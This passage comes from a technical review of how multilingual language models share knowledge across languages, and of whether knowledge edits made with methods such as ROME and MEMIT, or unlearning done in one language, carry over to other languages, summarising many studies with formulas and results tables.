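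Le and Li then selected neurons by how much they contributed to the model's output. Switching off their Vietnamese set cut Vietnamese accuracy to 22.3%, no better than guessing among four options, and cut English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%. Their Chinese set failed to isolate Chinese, as switching it off lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese. The neurons that matter most for one language seem to matter for others too.

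Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried to use these neurons to improve transfer between languages in two newer models. After fine-tuning on English examples, they boosted the neurons of a test language such as Hindi or Urdu, but this did not consistently improve results. Fine-tuning language-specific neurons worked no better than fine-tuning random ones.

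Switching the neurons off did little harm to Mondal and colleagues' XNLI results, where Hindi accuracy in Llama 3.1 went from 75.0% to 74.4%. But in question answering with the entropy method, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese, which conflicts with their conclusion that task performance suffered little. XNLI requires only one of three labels, while the question-answering responses had to match a reference text word for word. The neurons may therefore matter more for producing a language than for understanding it, which would also fit the Indonesian result.

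The selection of neurons is somewhat arbitrary. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that it depends heavily on the chosen thresholds, and Mondal and colleagues note that it depends on which languages the researchers include. More fundamentally, the method looks for neurons that most languages do not share, so it reveals very little about the other 99% of neurons. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reports that performance in a language drops further when researchers switch off the neurons it shares with some other languages as well as its own. Switching off more neurons would usually do more harm anyway, but the result is consistent with a large shared component.

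### The three-stage picture

Tang and colleagues proposed that a model handles languages in three stages. The first layers convert words from each language into a common form, the middle layers work mostly in that form, and the last layers convert the result into words of the output language. A question in Polish and its French translation would therefore share much of their processing in the middle layers. If so, a change to the middle layers should usually affect multiple languages, but a change to the last layers might affect only one.

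The distribution of language-specific neurons in the large Llama 2 model fits this well. The second layer had about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and each of the last four had more than 1,000. Inside the model, translations of the same sentence were most alike in the layers with few of these neurons. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) also found, in *From Neurons to Semantics*, that the neurons activated by translated sentences matched best in the middle layers.

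Experiments that interfere with a model especially support the last stage. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that appear to move the model's internal representations toward the output language. When the researchers switched off 1,000 of them in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, it often produced gibberish, but sometimes it gave a coherent and relevant answer in the wrong language. Those answers suggest that the model could still form the content of a response after losing the ability to express it in the right language.

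The evidence for the first stage is weaker. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found language-specific neurons concentrated in the deeper layers of newer models, unlike in Llama 2. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found them mainly in the final layers of models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and suggests that this fine-tuning absorbs the conversion of input into the shared representation. Developers usually apply safety interventions to such models, so an account based on older pretrained models may describe them poorly.

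Languages also don't share the middle layers equally. In Llama 3.1, Huang and colleagues' alignment score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for Italian and French but only 0.18 for Italian and Uighur. Sharing also depends on script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave models the same Hindi sentences in the usual Devanagari script and in Latin letters. The two versions activated mostly different language-specific neurons. Even in the middle layers of a 1-billion-weight model, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of neurons peaked at only about 0.3, and the neurons for the romanized sentences had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed which neurons were active much less than changing the script did.

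Models with 8 and 9 billion weights showed the same split between scripts even though they translated romanized text fairly well, so the smaller model's weak grasp of such text can't fully explain the split. But 0.3 is far above what chance would produce for such small sets of neurons. Verma and colleagues also used the entropy method, which limited their comparison to selective neurons, and the rest may well be shared. Their result is therefore better evidence against a completely shared middle than against a largely shared one. Still, they suggest that such differences between scripts could help explain why a change of script sometimes alters a model's safety behavior. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, so a developer who tests an intervention only in Devanagari may miss how it works for them.

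### Similar representations without shared weights

Much of the evidence that languages share the middle of a model is that translations have similar representations there. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen even when two languages share no weights.

One study compared small models that had each learned only one of nine languages, from separate collections of text. Two models at a time received translations of the same sentences, and the study measured how far sentences that were alike for one model were also alike for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity across the 36 pairs of languages was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled so that the translations no longer matched. Similarity was higher for related languages and for models trained on more text. Five larger models from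 different research groups gave similar results.

The researchers then looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's representations into another's. They fitted it on several thousand translated sentences and tested it on new ones. A sentence's nearest neighbor in the other model was its translation 0.2% of the time before the rotation and 88.7% after.

The rotation could also transfer facts between models. While the German model completed a sentence about a country's capital, Zhou and colleagues replaced its representation of that country (say, France) with the English model's rotated representation of another (say, Japan). The German model then gave more probability to the new country's capital in 85% of swaps. Success rates across five target languages ranged from 66% to 85%, compared with 76% to 98% for swaps within a single model and about 50% when random noise was used instead.

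Editing the English model would still not change the German one, because the two share no weights. Similarity between languages may come from the world they describe and the structure they have in common, so it does not by itself show that they share parts of a model.

Languages in one multilingual model pass through the same layers, so they are never as separate as the English and German models. But they could still use different neurons within those layers, or encode the same fact differently. When Zhou and colleagues swapped representations without the rotation, the swaps usually moved the German model away from the new answer, because it could not use the English model's encoding. A stricter test of sharing within one model would therefore swap representations between languages without any rotation, or disable something found in one language and look for the effect in another.

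*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment of the latter kind. Using only English prompts, the researchers found 3,000 neurons associated with one type of fact in a 7-billion-weight model. When they switched these neurons off and asked for the same facts in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, accuracy fell in nearly all of these languages. This is more direct evidence of sharing than any similarity score. However, a knowledge edit would have to replace an answer with the same new one in every language, which is harder than disrupting the answer in several.

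## Does a fact edited in one language change in the others?

A fact edited in one language usually changes only partly in the others. With the most studied methods, English edits often carry over to German but hardly at all to Hindi or Chinese. These methods calculate the new weights from a formula, and the same formula gives the share of an edit that should carry over to a translation.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

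Locate-and-edit methods find a layer where a change would alter a particular fact, then calculate the change. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022) treats a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. The first half of the layer turns its input into a list of numbers, the key k. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to produce a value, v = Wk, which the model passes to later layers.

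Suppose a developer wants to update the name of Norway's prime minister. ROME does this in three steps:

1. It records the key k* at the last token of the subject, "Norway", averaged over several random passages placed before it.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model complete the sentence with the new name.
3. It changes W so that k* now produces v*.

The edit has to shift the layer's output for k* by r = v* − Wk*. Many changes to W would do this, and ROME chooses the one that least disturbs what the layer does with other text. It collects the keys from a large sample of ordinary text in a matrix K, then minimizes the total squared change in their values, ‖ΔW K‖², on the condition that ΔW k* = r. Setting the derivative to zero shows that ΔW C must be a multiple of k*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. The condition then fixes the multiple:

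ΔW = r (k*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is the covariance of the keys, calculated without subtracting their mean, and it measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. The update is a rank-one matrix, which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

### How much of the edit reaches a translation

A question in another language, or about another fact, has its own key k. After the edit, the layer's output for that key is

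(W + ΔW)k = Wk + r × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The question therefore receives the same shift r, scaled by a fraction that measures how much its key overlaps with the edited one. This fraction determines how strongly a calculated edit affects another input, as the inner product of gradients does for a training step. The developer usually wants it to be 1 for a translation and 0 for an unrelated fact.

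For example, take keys with three entries, and suppose ordinary text uses the first entry heavily, so that C has 100, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C⁻¹ then gives the first entry a weight of 0.01 and each of the others a weight of 1. These keys are invented:

| Question | Key | k*ᵀC⁻¹k | Fraction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited English question | (10, 3, 0) | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 |
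| German translation | (10, 0.4, 3) | 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 0.22 |
| Hindi translation | (2.5, 0, 3) | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Unrelated English fact | (10, −0.3, 3) | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.01 |

Without C⁻¹, the unrelated fact would receive 91% of the shift, because its key has the same large first entry. C⁻¹ discounts that entry, which protects the unrelated fact but also cuts the Hindi translation's share from 23% to 2.5%. So C⁻¹ can limit an edit's spread to other languages as well as its effect on unrelated facts.

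The German and Hindi fractions in this example are close to measured values. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured the overlap with English keys in layer 20 of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. It averaged 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. German reached about 0.4 in an earlier layer, but Hindi and Urdu stayed below 0.08 throughout.

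A shift that reaches the translation may also point in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues calculated the shift that editing directly in German would have produced, and split it into a part along the English shift and a part at right angles to it. These parts averaged 0.47 and 0.91 times the length of the English shift. The English edit produced 0.21 of the first part and none of the second.

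Much of this mismatch in direction has little to do with language, though they regard it as the main obstacle. In a test on 21 facts, the part at right angles was 0.72 for an English paraphrase, 0.83 for an English sentence that stated the fact in reverse, 0.83 for German, and 0.92 to 1.03 for Urdu, Hindi and Chinese. ROME edits often work on English paraphrases, so a large mismatch can't by itself stop an edit from spreading. The total gap between the shift delivered and the shift needed also correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.22) with how much worse an English edit did than a direct one.

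### Editing thousands of facts together

MEMIT, a 2023 extension of ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. In each layer, it puts the keys of the edited facts in a matrix K₁ and the required shifts in a matrix R, and calculates

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C also includes a factor that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. ROME requires its one key to produce exactly the new value. Thousands of these exact requirements would conflict, so MEMIT allows a small error on each fact to reduce the overall disturbance.

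Every question now receives a mixture of all the shifts, each scaled by the question's overlap with that fact's key. In batches of 50 edits, Verma and colleagues divided the combined size of the shifts from the wrong facts by the size of the shift from the right one. The ratio was between 4 and 5 for German and between 8 and 20 for Hindi and Urdu. If all 50 shifts were equally strong, it would be 7, the square root of 49. A Hindi question therefore typically received the shift for some other fact at least as strongly as the shift for its own.

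AlphaEdit, a later method, removes from the update any component along the directions that existing keys use most. The same study used it to insert false answers into Llama 3.1 in English. On average, the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's rose about 2,600-fold in English and 100-fold in German, but only 1.3-fold in Hindi and 1.2-fold in Urdu and Chinese. In the smaller Gemma 3, AlphaEdit produced large changes in all five languages on one dataset and almost none on another.

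### Early tests in English and Chinese

Researchers usually judge an edit by four criteria:

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the question used in the edit.
- **Generality:** it also gives the new answer to paraphrases of that question.
- **Locality:** it answers unrelated questions as before.
- **Portability:** it can reason from the new fact, for example by naming the new prime minister's party.

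Locality here refers only to collateral damage. Testing generality in a language other than the source language measures cross-lingual spread.

In *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) applied these criteria to English and Chinese edits. They had GPT-4 translate 1,037 English test cases into Chinese, and human translators corrected about 6% of the translations. They then tested seven methods on models with about 7 billion weights: ROME; MEMIT; ordinary fine-tuning; MEND, which trains a second network to adjust the fine-tuning gradient; KN, which changes individual neurons; SERAC, which keeps edits in a separate memory; and IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt alongside worked examples.

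The table shows results for a Llama 2 model with extra Chinese training. The generality scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Method | English edit: English generality | English edit: Chinese generality | English edit: Chinese locality | Chinese edit: Chinese generality | Chinese edit: English generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 35.0 | 20.2 | 73.0 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
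| SERAC | 89.6 | 21.9 | 97.7 | 71.8 | 19.9 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 92.3 | 41.6 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| MEND | 49.3 | 20.7 | 95.3 | 47.0 | 20.4 |
| KN | 11.0 | 12.3 | 43.7 | 12.2 | 10.6 |
| ROME | 72.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 60.4 | 20.2 |
| MEMIT | 77.6 | 23.9 | 98.1 | 64.2 | 20.4 |

The gap is even clearer when only exactly correct answers count. After English edits with MEMIT, the model got 61% of English paraphrases right and 4% of Chinese ones. Baichuan 2, the strongest model in the study, got 73% and 11%. The reliability scores for Chinese edits look unsafe to use because they are far below the scores on Chinese paraphrases of the same questions (for MEMIT, 25.8 against 64.2). Scoring reliability in English would explain this difference.

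IKE was the only method that worked well across languages, and it does not change the weights. Its success shows that the model could read a fact in English and use it to answer in Chinese, so the other methods failed because of how they wrote the fact into the weights. But IKE also badly disturbed unrelated Chinese answers.

Portability was poor even in the source language. After an English edit with MEMIT, the model answered only 0.1% of the English reasoning questions exactly right. The edit changed the answer to one question and its paraphrases, but the model could barely use the new fact for anything else. This makes it less surprising that the change rarely reached a second language.

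### Do Chinese and English share one store of facts?

Most tests of cross-lingual editing use questions translated from English, which can sound unnatural and mention few people or works that matter to speakers of the other language. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) instead starts with questions written in Chinese. The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted these questions and their English versions in 24 fields, from Chinese literature to science. After human review, 1,010 questions remained, each with a true answer and a false one for the edit to insert.

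They edited 1,000 of these facts at once in Chinese, in English or in both, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET (a refinement of MEMIT) on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. These are the reliability scores for MEMIT on two of the models, in percent:

| Language of the edits | Llama 3, tested in Chinese | Llama 3, tested in English | Qwen2, tested in Chinese | Qwen2, tested in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
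| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 | 67.6 | 22.4 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 | 46.6 | 80.7 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 | 63.9 | 82.1 |

The 44.4% for English edits tested in Chinese probably doesn't reflect partial spread, because scores count matching tokens and a model can get some credit without any edit. Hu and colleagues give no scores for unedited models, but PMET seems to have had almost no effect on Llama 3, which scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English after PMET edits in either language. Compared with those scores, MEMIT's edits hardly spread in either direction. Smaller batches and edits to other layers gave similar results. In one demonstration, the researchers inserted different false answers for the same fact in the two languages, and the model then gave a different answer in each.

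Damage from an edit could also stay in one language. After edits in Chinese with MEMIT, Mistral 7B scored 12% on unrelated questions in Chinese but 86% in English.

To explain the independence, Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes that MEMIT made in one layer of Llama 3. The Chinese and English changes were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.03 to 0.04. If one key retrieved a fact in both languages, the two changes should have been nearly identical. Their sum nearly matched the change from editing in both languages at once, with a cosine above 0.97. Hu and colleagues concluded that current models store knowledge for different languages in separate subspaces.

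These numbers are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. For rank-one edits, the cosine between two weight changes is the product of two other cosines, one between the shifts and one between the key parts, C⁻¹k*. The figures from Verma and colleagues imply a cosine of about 0.3 between the English and Chinese shifts, so a cosine of 0.1 between the key parts would bring the product down to 0.03. Two edits can therefore look almost unrelated even if their shifts and their key parts are both somewhat similar. CLM-Bench also doesn't compare the edits for two English paraphrases of one fact, which might differ considerably too. And the researchers chose, from the four layers they examined, the one where Chinese and English differed most.

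The additivity is partly built into MEMIT. When C is much larger than K₁K₁ᵀ, the formula reduces to R K₁ᵀC⁻¹, so the update for two groups of facts is the sum of their separate updates, whatever the facts are. Additivity also breaks down with more languages. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited 700 facts separately in each of 12 languages and added up the changes. The resulting model scored about 0% in every language, even on unrelated questions. Fully independent edits should not have interfered like this. Small overlaps can add up. If the edits in the eleven other languages each add a fifth of the shift that a question gets from its own language's edit, together they add more than twice that shift.

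An edit could also override the old answer without removing the stored fact because, as Verma and colleagues stress, these methods write to a layer that may play little part in recalling it. Languages could still share the steps before or after that layer. This would fit the earlier finding that switching off neurons identified using English prompts disrupted the same facts in other languages. But the editing results are evidence against the simplest version of a shared store, in which one key retrieves a fact in every language.

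### Making one edit hold everywhere

The most direct way to change a fact in every language is to edit it in each one, provided the calculation accounts for all of them. When Lee and colleagues included the keys from all 12 languages in the covariance before calculating each language's edit, Llama 3.1 averaged 59.6% on the four criteria, compared with 63.9% for separate models edited in one language each. But a developer would need a correct translation of every new fact into each language, and users could still ask about it in a language that hadn't been edited.

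Verma and colleagues tried making the keys more alike before editing. They fine-tuned ten layers of Llama 3.1 so that translations of the same fact had similar representations, which raised the overlap with English from 0.21 to 0.86 for German and from 0.03 to 0.62 for Hindi. They then made English edits with ROME and counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one:

| | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
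|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| After alignment | 61.2% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 39.5% |

Urdu and Chinese improved, Hindi barely changed and German got worse, even though overlap had risen sharply in all four. The alignment also lowered XNLI accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every language.

The largest gains come from keeping new facts outside the weights. In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on examples that paired a new fact in one language with a question in another. Only some of the questions concerned the fact, so the model learned when to use it. A second round of training rewarded answers in the language of the question. After training, new facts go into an external store, and the system retrieves them when a question is relevant.

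They compared this system, X-KDE, with other methods on Llama 2, using English edits:

| Method | Chinese reliability | Chinese portability | Chinese locality | English locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 49.9 | 51.8 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT | 52.1 | 52.2 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| IKE | 67.8 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 57.0 |
| X-KDE | 94.8 | 77.4 | 95.1 | 90.2 |

X-KDE scored over 40 points higher than MEMIT on reliability in Chinese, but its locality scores were about 4 points lower in Chinese and 8 points lower in English. Across 11 other languages and English, reliability averaged 90.2 for X-KDE and 59.2 for MEMIT. The difference was largest in Thai, where X-KDE scored 89.7 and MEMIT scored 36.4.

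The effect on general ability was mixed. The average over nine benchmarks rose from 30.2 to 38.0, but more than half of the gain came from one Chinese commonsense test, where the score rose from 4.7 to 45.1. Scores on two English commonsense tests fell by almost 5 points each.

An external store is better suited to updating a fact, such as who is prime minister, than to deleting private information, such as a home address. The old fact stays in the model's weights, so anyone who obtains the model without the store can still try to extract it.

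### What happens after many edits in a row?

Facts keep changing, so a developer may edit the same model thousands of times. In English, this used to ruin models fairly quickly. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods, scores on general language tasks fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. A new method avoided this collapse through all 20,877 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a way to make successive edits equivalent to one large batch, which preserved general language understanding after 10,000 edits. Both papers tested general ability on English benchmarks, so they could have missed damage to other languages, like the damage to Mistral's Chinese.

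Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, tested this in several languages. They made 2,400 edits in batches of 100, divided equally among English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese, and then measured accuracy on the edited facts and average F1 on four multilingual tasks:

| Method | Llama 3: edited facts | Llama 3: general tasks | Qwen 2.5: edited facts | Qwen 2.5: general tasks |
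|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 31.2 | 69.3 | 33.5 | 71.9 |
| ROME | 0.4 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| MEMIT | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 73.0 |
| LangEdit | 82.5 | 66.2 | 93.9 | 74.1 |

The paper's own method, LangEdit, starts each batch by finding the directions that the keys of earlier edits used. It removes these directions from the new update, so that the update's overlap with those keys is close to zero. LangEdit did about a third as much damage to Llama 3's general abilities as AlphaEdit did.

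Editing in several languages may be especially harmful, but the evidence is unclear because the tests with more languages also had more edits. With MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 kept its general abilities intact (73.4) after 1,600 edits in English and Chinese, but collapsed in the six-language test. When Sun and colleagues compared AlphaEdit in one language and in six, general scores were 3 to 15 points lower in the six-language model, which had received six times as many edits.

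With LangEdit, edits still spread usefully between related languages. In a separate test, the researchers edited Llama 3 in some languages and asked about the same facts in a related language left out of the editing. Accuracy rose from about 31% to 56% in French and Spanish, and from about 31% to 59% in English. These gains are far larger than the apparent spread between English and Chinese in CLM-Bench, which is consistent with the keys of related languages overlapping more.

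In another test, Llama 3 was edited only in English and relied on machine translation for the other languages. It scored 75.5 on the general tasks, well above LangEdit's 66.2, but accuracy on the edited facts dropped from 82.5% to 63.0%, probably because of translation errors.

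## Does unlearning in one language carry over to the others?

Unlearning in one language usually weakens a fact in other languages too, but the effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly complete removal. The size of the effect depends on the unlearning method and the languages involved, including the one in which the model first learned the fact. Most unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, unlike the editing methods that calculate new weights from a formula, so its spread depends on how well the gradients for a question and its translation align.

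### Four ways to make a model forget

Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer to a question in the forget set, and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning. Ordinary training minimizes −log p. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, drops the minus sign and minimizes

L_GA = log p

averaged over the forget set. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% reduces it as much as cutting p from 10% to 1%, so training keeps pushing after the model has forgotten the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that in a simple classifier the push is proportional to 1 − p, which makes it strongest once the answer is already gone. In their tests on a language model, gradient ascent alone soon produced gibberish.

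Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = log p − log p_R

Here p_R is the probability of the correct answer to a question the model should still be able to answer. Many methods also penalize any change in the model's predictions on the retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead makes the push fade as the model forgets. It minimizes

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

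where β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient for gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1. With β = 1, w is down to 0.02 when p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, and training on that answer nearly stops. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.77 at that point, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than this gentler method does.

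Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For unlearning, the preferred answer is "I don't know", with probability q (and q₀ before unlearning), and the rejected one is the truth:

L_DPO = −(1/β) log σ(β log(q/q₀) − β log(p/p₀))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The loss falls as "I don't know" becomes more probable relative to the true answer. This gives the model a sensible reply to fall back on, but it could learn to give that reply without losing the fact.

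For a single answer, NPO changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent but in ever smaller steps, so its effect should spread less to other languages simply because the total change is smaller. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out that unlearning may also leave traces of a fact in languages that are only partly aligned with the source language.

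### Early evidence

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, made the open model BLOOM unlearn a set of English sentences. BLOOM could still predict their translations almost as well as before. They measured this with memorization accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct.

Their remedy was to unlearn in every language together, picking a language at random for each batch of text. To protect other text, they used a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher:

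L_retain = κ L_teacher + (1 − κ) L_text

L_teacher measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the teacher's, L_text is the ordinary training loss, and κ is the teacher's average confidence in the text. When the original model handles a language well, κ is high and the new model mostly imitates the original. κ is often low for a language such as Telugu, so the new model learns more from the text itself.

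With this method, the 3-billion-weight BLOOM's accuracy on the 32 sentences it was supposed to forget fell from 35.8% to 17.8% in English, and from 27.2% to 17.0% on average in four low-resource languages. On other sentences it fell by only 1 to 2 points. But the original model had predicted the 32 sentences no better than the others (35.8% against 36.6% in English), so it had probably never memorized them. If so, the finding that English unlearning didn't carry over is weak evidence about what happens with text a model has memorized.

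A second test used facts, many of which BLOOM did know. In English, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 19.8% on the targeted facts and stayed at about 47% on other facts. The developer still needs the forget set in every language, so the method works around poor carry-over without improving it.

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, controlled more carefully what their model had learned. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on articles about 100 news stories. The accurate articles were all in English, but each of nine versions of the model was also trained on false articles in a different language. They then applied gradient difference using newly written articles and counted how many answers still repeated the false claims.

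When the false articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When the articles were in another language, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% of those in the language of the articles, and further training did not help. The table shows how the number of false answers changed in these harder cases:

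| Language of unlearning | English questions | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
| Language of the false articles | +11% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | +25% | +117% |
| English and the language of the false articles | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

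The increases are alarming, but some probably started from small numbers. For example, the model trained on false articles in Hausa repeated their claims in 82 of 100 answers to Hausa questions and in at most 11 of 100 in any other language. Lu and Koehn concluded that unlearning can push false information from one language into others. Gradient ascent could do this because making one wording of a claim less probable makes other outputs more probable, and these may include the same claim in another language.

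When asked questions in low-resource languages, the models often answered partly in the language of the false articles, whereas in high-resource languages they were more likely to answer in English. This may be why unlearning in only English or only the original language was not enough. Unlearning in both worked well, but it requires the developer to know, or work out, where the false claim came from.

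### A test with invented authors

For most real facts, nobody knows which texts a model learned them from, or how it would answer if it hadn't been trained on those texts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by inventing 200 authors, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who was born in Kuwait City and won the Prix Goncourt. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author.

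Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The pairs about the other authors form the retain set. The forgotten authors should appear nowhere else in the model's training data, so a second model trained only on the retain set shows how the first should behave after forgetting.

One of TOFU's measures is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length:

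P(answer | question)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. Another measure, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one, with the same adjustment for length. A low ratio means that the model still favors the truth, even if it no longer repeats the exact wording it learned.

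### Teaching, unlearning and questioning in different languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model about TOFU's fictional authors in one language, made it unlearn two of them in a second, and asked about those two in a third, covering every combination of the five languages. Their main unlearning method was preference training toward "I don't know". Another model scored whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and human annotators agreed with 89% of its judgments. Scores are given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

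Many of the combinations provide little evidence about carry-over because of a floor effect. If a model barely knew a fact in some language, its score there cannot fall far. Qwen2.5-7B, taught in English, scored 93 on English questions but only 10 on Turkish ones. Unlearning in English then lowered its Turkish score by 4 points out of a possible 10, so the small drop does not establish poor carry-over. Converting the drop to a percentage does not solve the problem, since some of those 10 points may have come from lucky guesses.

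The floor effect disappears if the questions are in the language of teaching, where the model scored at least 82 before unlearning. These are the results for Qwen, with changes in points:

| Taught and asked in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Chinese | Unlearned in German | Unlearned in Russian | Unlearned in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
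| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in the language a model was taught in removed almost all of what it had been taught, while unlearning in another language sometimes removed a lot but often very little. The model taught in German lost 41 points when it unlearned in English and only 3 when it unlearned in Chinese. Unlearning in any other language failed to remove what the model had learned in Chinese.

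The most surprising result came from the model taught in Turkish. It scored just 11 on English questions, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. When Xiang and colleagues told the model to answer English questions in Turkish, its score rose by 33 points. Evidently, the model could retrieve many of the Turkish facts when asked in English but had difficulty putting the answers into English. Unlearning in English could therefore disrupt facts that the model could not express in English.

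Even if a model can reach a fact from another language, unlearning may not carry over between the two languages. Across all language pairs, the gains from this kind of prompting correlated at 0.50 with the carry-over of unlearning, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The largest gain, 61 points, came when the model taught in English answered German questions in English, but unlearning in German lowered that model's performance in English by only 17 points.

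Xiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to language family and script, and say that carry-over is strongest between languages that share both, such as English and German. But when the model unlearned in English, it lost more in Turkish, which is unrelated to English, than in German. Script seems to fit the results better, perhaps because of the names in the questions. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in each question, and a name looks much the same in English, German and Turkish, but probably not in Chinese or Russian. A model that learns to answer "I don't know" when it sees a certain name would then give that answer in all three languages that use the Latin alphabet.

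Unlearning in English also affects the other languages more than unlearning in those languages affects English. Xiang and colleagues suggest that unlearning causes more forgetting in other languages when it is done in a language with a large share of the data. But Chinese, which they also count as a large-share language, had no stronger an effect here than German or Turkish.

### What if the model knows the fact in every language?

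Pretraining may teach a model the same fact in several languages. Xiang and colleagues imitated this by teaching Qwen about the authors in all five. It then scored at least 92 in each language before unlearning, so the floor effect is absent from the whole table:

| Unlearned in | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in German | Asked in Russian | Asked in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
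| English | −88 | −8 | −45 | −19 | −49 |
| Chinese | −11 | −90 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
| German | −39 | −8 | −84 | −21 | −28 |
| Russian | −13 | −7 | −13 | −85 | −11 |
| Turkish | −32 | −5 | −30 | −11 | −87 |
| English, German and Russian | −94 | −68 | −95 | −97 | −79 |

On average, unlearning in a single language lowered the model's score by 87 points in that language and by 20 in each of the others. The last row is more encouraging for a developer who wants to delete something in every language. Unlearning in English, German or Russian alone lowered the Chinese score by 7 or 8 points, but unlearning in all three together lowered it by 68. Some of this may come from longer training, because the combined forget set had three times as many examples. The result is still very different from Lu and Koehn's, where unlearning in twenty languages increased false answers in the rest. But the model kept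 about a third of its score in Chinese, so a developer could not treat the facts as deleted there.

Xiang and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Gemma2-9B, and also tried NPO and gradient ascent. The scores before unlearning show that these extra methods were evidently run on Gemma as well. Averaging the results for models taught and questioned in the same language gives these drops in points:

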